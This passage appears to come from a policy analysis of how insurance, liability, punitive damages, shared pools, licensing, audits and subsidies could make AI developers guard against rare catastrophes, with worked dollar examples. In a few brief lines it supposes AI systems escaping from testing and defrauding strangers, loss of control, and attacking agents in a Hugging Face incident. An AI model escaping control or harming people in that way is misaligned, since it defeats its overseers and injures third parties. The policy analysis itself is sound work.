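Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI, and they cover failures an insurer can test for, such as wrong answers or leaked data. There appears to be no public evidence that a frontier developer has received a lower premium for better protection against catastrophic misuse or loss of control, nor any claims data showing that audited systems cause fewer losses. Prices in individual contracts may well depend on safety practices, but insurers rarely publish those prices.

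Low coverage limits would weaken the incentive even if insurers could judge the risk perfectly. In the earlier example, a $20 million measure halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the developer adopted the measure, an insurer with $300 million at stake would save an average of $150,000 a year, so the insurer could afford to offer a yearly discount of at most that amount.

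## How could AI developers be made to pay for rare disasters in advance?

The Trump administration would rather enforce existing liability law than write new safety rules for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told developers, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). But it is still unsettled whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*), and legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough.

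Liability also affects small and large developers very differently. In the earlier example, a safety measure costing $20 million a year halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. If courts always hold the developer liable, the measure is worth this much a year:

| Cost of the disaster | To society | To a firm worth $10 billion | To a firm worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | $5 million | $50 million |
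| $10 trillion | $5 billion | $5 million | $500 million |

The smaller firm won't buy the measure in either case, but the trillion-dollar firm will buy it in both. For the $100 billion disaster, it would buy the measure even if courts held it liable only half the time, because the measure would still be worth $25 million to the firm.

Laws that make suing easier would therefore influence the largest developers most. Raising the probability of liability from 50% to 100% would add $25 million to the large firm's gain, but only $2.5 million to the small firm's. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties for civil and criminal liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft bill to help injured people sue developers.

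Even a trillion-dollar firm can be judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay for all the harm it caused. A disaster that killed a million people would cost about $10 trillion, at the $10 million or so that American regulators often assign to a life, but the firm could lose at most $1 trillion. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 1,000 each year, halving it would save society an expected $5 billion a year but save the firm only $500 million. The firm would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion a year to do so.

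Trout (2025) considers a smaller bill of $20 billion in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* That would probably not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but it could bankrupt many start-ups. Trout was surprised to conclude that limited assets are not the industry's main problem. The race for market share and founders' overconfidence seem to matter more. Even a rich developer will value the measure at $5 million if it thinks the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster is 1 in 10,000.

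### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

Courts could not collect damages after human extinction, and few could collect much after a disaster that bankrupted the developer. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay earlier. They would be strictly liable for certain harms, as people who blast with dynamite are. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that indicated a risk of an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that disaster's expected cost.

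Suppose the weakness that could cause the $100 billion disaster also has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, and the measure halves both risks. The $10 billion firm would be unable to pay $90 billion of the disaster's damages, which averages $90 million a year. Courts would have to add $4.5 billion to the damages for each small accident to recover that amount. The measure would then be worth about $51 million a year to the firm, so the firm would buy it.

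But $4.5 billion is 45 times the harm done, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. If courts capped punitive damages at nine times compensation, the measure would be worth only $15 million. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, adds that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this, though a statute might not get around the constitutional limit.

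The scheme also works only if small accidents are fairly common. If the small accident had a yearly chance of 1 in 500, the extra damages would have to be $45 billion, more than the firm could pay, and the measure would again be worth only $15 million. In a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability handles uninsurable risks badly when they come without warning.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents that warn of a disaster without making the disaster itself less likely. For example, a $5 million filter that stopped nine in ten small accidents but did nothing about the disaster would save the firm $83 million a year in expected damages. Once the filter was in place, the real safety measure would be worth less than $10 million to the firm. Weil acknowledges this danger and would give most weight to whether preventing the small harm also reduces the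 large one. That rule is sensible, but a court would have to estimate how a precaution affects a kind of disaster that has never happened.

A trillion-dollar developer could pay for the $100 billion disaster, so no punitive damages would be needed. For the $10 trillion disaster, punitive damages would come to $450 billion per small accident, and it is hard to imagine a court awarding that much for an accident that caused $100 million of harm.

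Weil's proposal rests on theory, because no country seems to have tried punitive damages for unrealised risks. The studies of medical devices suggest only that ordinary liability can make manufacturers more careful. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the added safety is worth.

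### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Trout would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. The policies would have to cover weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, which most policies now exclude. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

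In the example, the insurer's power to refuse cover matters much more than its discounts. Even if the insurer covers $20 billion, roughly the most Trout thinks the commercial market could cover for one company, the measure saves the insurer an average of only $10 million a year. That saving and the small firm's own $5 million gain still add up to less than the measure costs.

An insurer can make a safety measure a condition of cover, and a developer that needs insurance to operate will then pay for the measure. The insurer doesn't pay for it, so even a small reduction in the insurer's risk makes the measure worth requiring, provided no competitor offers cover without it. The requirement would also work on a trillion-dollar developer, unless the developer could insure itself.

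Insurers may not want to sell this coverage. They told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, when the fair price in the example is $300,000. Insurers apparently either fear that the risk is much larger or charge heavily because they don't know how large it is. Trout expects most to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. These conversations are the closest thing to a survey of how insurers would respond, and no one appears to have run an experiment with insurers or developers.

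If insurers refused to provide cover, Trout would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. As a fallback, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

Insuring against AI disasters would mean pricing events with no history. In Trout's case studies, insurers coped fairly well with nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths, which they had thought about in advance, but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long Covid lockdowns. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. This would at least make insurers think through the scenarios, though nobody could check the prices for a long time.

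Insurers may find it even harder to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that they can, given their record in computer security. Trout concedes much of this, but replies that premiums based on the scale of a developer's operations would still discourage reckless growth. The concession is a large one, because private insurance worked for fuel tanks partly by charging more for the dangerous ones.

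Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian working group in *Liability and Insurance Comments* that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a developer doesn't have to compensate its victims, its insurer has no claims to pay and therefore no reason to inspect the developer.

A bond has similar limits. If the $10 billion firm sets aside $5 billion of its own money, victims are more likely to be paid, but the firm has no more to lose than before. If an outside company guarantees the bond, as in Texas, that company also wants the firm to be careful, but nobody is likely to guarantee the missing $90 billion. The evidence for compulsory cover is still better than the evidence for punitive damages, although it comes from accidents that were common and easy to understand.

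### A shared pool and a state backstop

For larger sums, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a model based on nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for AI events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and their customers and suppliers would not be liable. Developers would have to buy insurance, which insurers would provide by pooling their capacity. A cap on liability would keep premiums affordable.

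A cap near the American nuclear total of about $16 billion would not change the $10 billion firm's incentive, but it would cut the trillion-dollar firm's gain from $50 million to $8 million, so that firm would stop buying the measure. Trout wants a cap well above what developers could pay themselves, but doubts that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make them more careful.

Under a proposal by Benjamin Gil Friedman, described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), developers would jointly cover whatever a bankrupt competitor could not pay. Suppose ten developers are each worth $10 billion and one disaster would bankrupt them all. The measure would still be worth only $5 million to the developer that buys it, but it would also be worth $5 million to each of the other nine. The combined gain of $50 million gives them good reason to inspect one another and insist on the measure.

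Developers would have to show competitors some of their most valuable secrets, though, and careful developers would help pay for disasters caused by reckless ones. If each of the ten developers were worth $1 trillion, the duty to share the bill would not matter until a disaster cost more than that. The nuclear industry's peer inspections are an encouraging precedent, but the shared bill was probably not the main reason for them.

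Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) suggest in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that a mutual insurer could enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. The insurer would need to define what it covers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident, and such a dispute has already arisen in California over the attack on Hugging Face.

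In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes federal reinsurance for the largest losses, on top of compulsory private insurance and an industry pool. This could make developers less careful. If the state covered everything above $20 billion for free, taxpayers would bear $80 million of the $100 million in expected yearly harm, and developers would have no reason to reduce that part of the harm.

Charging developers for the government's disaster backstop may be the answer. Trout suggests that the state could set premiums by risk, which would work like a tax on risk. If a $20 million safety measure cut the fair premium from $80 million a year to $40 million, it would save a developer of any size more than it cost. In theory, this is the neatest of the financial schemes, because it doesn't depend on the developer's wealth, its beliefs or a lawsuit. But the government would have to estimate the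 odds of a disaster and check developers' precautions, while the companies lobbied for lower premiums. A flat fee would be easier to run but would do nothing for safety, as with the state funds for fuel tanks.

### A licence before release

Requiring approval before release would work like the ban on sale in the example. It would persuade even a firm that thought the disaster impossible to do the safety work and accept the delay before release. It should work at least as well on a trillion-dollar developer, which has more profit to lose. Europe's car rules are evidence that requiring approval can change what companies sell, but not that it prevents rare disasters.

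However, the regulator has to know what to demand, and there is no agreed test for whether a powerful model is safe. A licence that applied only at release would also not have covered much of the danger at Hugging Face, because most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet released. To prevent such accidents, the licence would have to cover testing, and inspectors would need access to developers' internal systems.

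Rules can also target the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Both can spend money to make the system safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. The table applies the simplest version of the paper's economic model to invented numbers. Each unit of safety brings in 2 units of revenue, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

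| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the adapted product | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.55 for the developer, 1.1 for the adapted product | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Under the weak standard, the developer stops spending on safety because it knows the adapter must make up the difference, and the product ends up less safe than with no rule. If the developer and the adapter each have a standard to meet, the product is safer and both earn more, since neither can leave the work to the other. The model assumes that buyers value safety and that regulators can measure it, which is doubtful for rare disasters. The result is still a good argument against regulating only the businesses that use AI.

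*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic has shown Congress its own draft law on AI safety and security. Developers understand the technology better than legislators do, but they have an interest in standards they already meet.

### Audits that protect a developer in court

A milder form of approval would reward developers for passing an outside audit, as California's SB 813 originally proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analysis describes an early draft that gave developers civil immunity for harm from models that a private body had certified. Another draft would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. The bill became law in September 2026 without this protection, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law requires the state to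 make arrangements by 2028 for selecting and overseeing independent bodies that assess AI risks.

Immunity appeals most to the developers that least need the incentive. The $10 billion developer expects to pay at most $10 million a year for disasters, so it wouldn't spend $20 million on the measure just to avoid that bill, though protection from ordinary lawsuits might make it worthwhile. The trillion-dollar developer would gladly get certified, but it already had reason to buy the measure, and immunity would remove its reason to do more. A second measure that halved the remaining risk would be worth $25 million a year to it before certification and nothing afterwards.

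The outcome would also depend on who picked the auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that certifiers who lose nothing when they are wrong will be too lenient, and contrasts them with the American institute that rates cars for safety. Car insurers fund that institute, and they want accurate ratings because they pay the claims. Gujarat's experiment is strong evidence for changing how auditors are chosen and paid, but there seems to be no comparable evidence that legal protection makes developers safer.

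### Subsidies and spending quotas

The government could instead pay for some of the precautions. In the example, a subsidy of just over $15 million would persuade the small firm to adopt the measure, since the firm would itself gain $5 million from it. A 25 percent tax credit would cover only $5 million, too little to change the firm's decision. A trillion-dollar developer that judges the risk correctly would adopt the measure anyway, so the whole subsidy would be wasted.

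Subsidies make more sense for research that competitors can copy, because the developer that funds it pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. In a survey that Trout cites, 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted society to prioritize safety research more. Trout also cites two proposals for tax incentives, one of them by the legal scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel. No one appears to have tested either proposal on AI developers.

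A spending quota would cost the state less, but developers could meet it with work they wanted to do anyway. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research and development in 2024, so a 1 percent quota would have been $50 million. The company could have spent all of that on making ChatGPT invent fewer facts, which is arguably safety work but also improves the product. American hospitals bought more encryption when the law rewarded it, but publicised data losses did not fall. A quota would need a narrow definition of catastrophic risk research and someone able to enforce it.

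### Misuse, open models and developers abroad

Many disasters would involve a criminal who misuses a model, and a court may decide that the criminal alone is to blame. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball accepts that a developer should probably pay if its model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers, but he opposes using negligence suits to make developers police their customers. If courts excused the developer in three-quarters of disasters, the measure would be worth only $12.5 million to the trillion-dollar firm, which would stop buying it. Trout proposes making the developer liable by statute, because the developer is usually best placed to prevent the harm. Insurance conditions and licences avoid part of the problem, since they apply before anyone has to assign blame.

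Openly released models are harder to deal with because, after release, the developer can't monitor users, repair every copy or withdraw the model. An insurer can't end that risk by cancelling the policy, and licensing helps only if the regulator refuses a licence before release. Developers that give models away may also earn too little to pay for insurance. Strict liability could drive them out of the market, as it drove suppliers of raw materials out of medical implants. That might be the right result for the most dangerous models, but it would be a serious loss if the rule also covered ordinary ones.

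Large developers could afford most of these schemes more easily than small ones. At the prices insurers quoted to Trout, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, a small expense for a company with tens of billions in revenue but more than most start-ups could pay. Trout would therefore require only the few developers at the frontier to insure, or make the required amount rise with a developer's activity.

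A duty tied to sales would still apply to a developer that moved abroad, if it wanted to keep selling in the country. The duty would not control what the developer did in its laboratory before release. A foreign developer with no local sales or assets could ignore the bill, even if its model caused the disaster.
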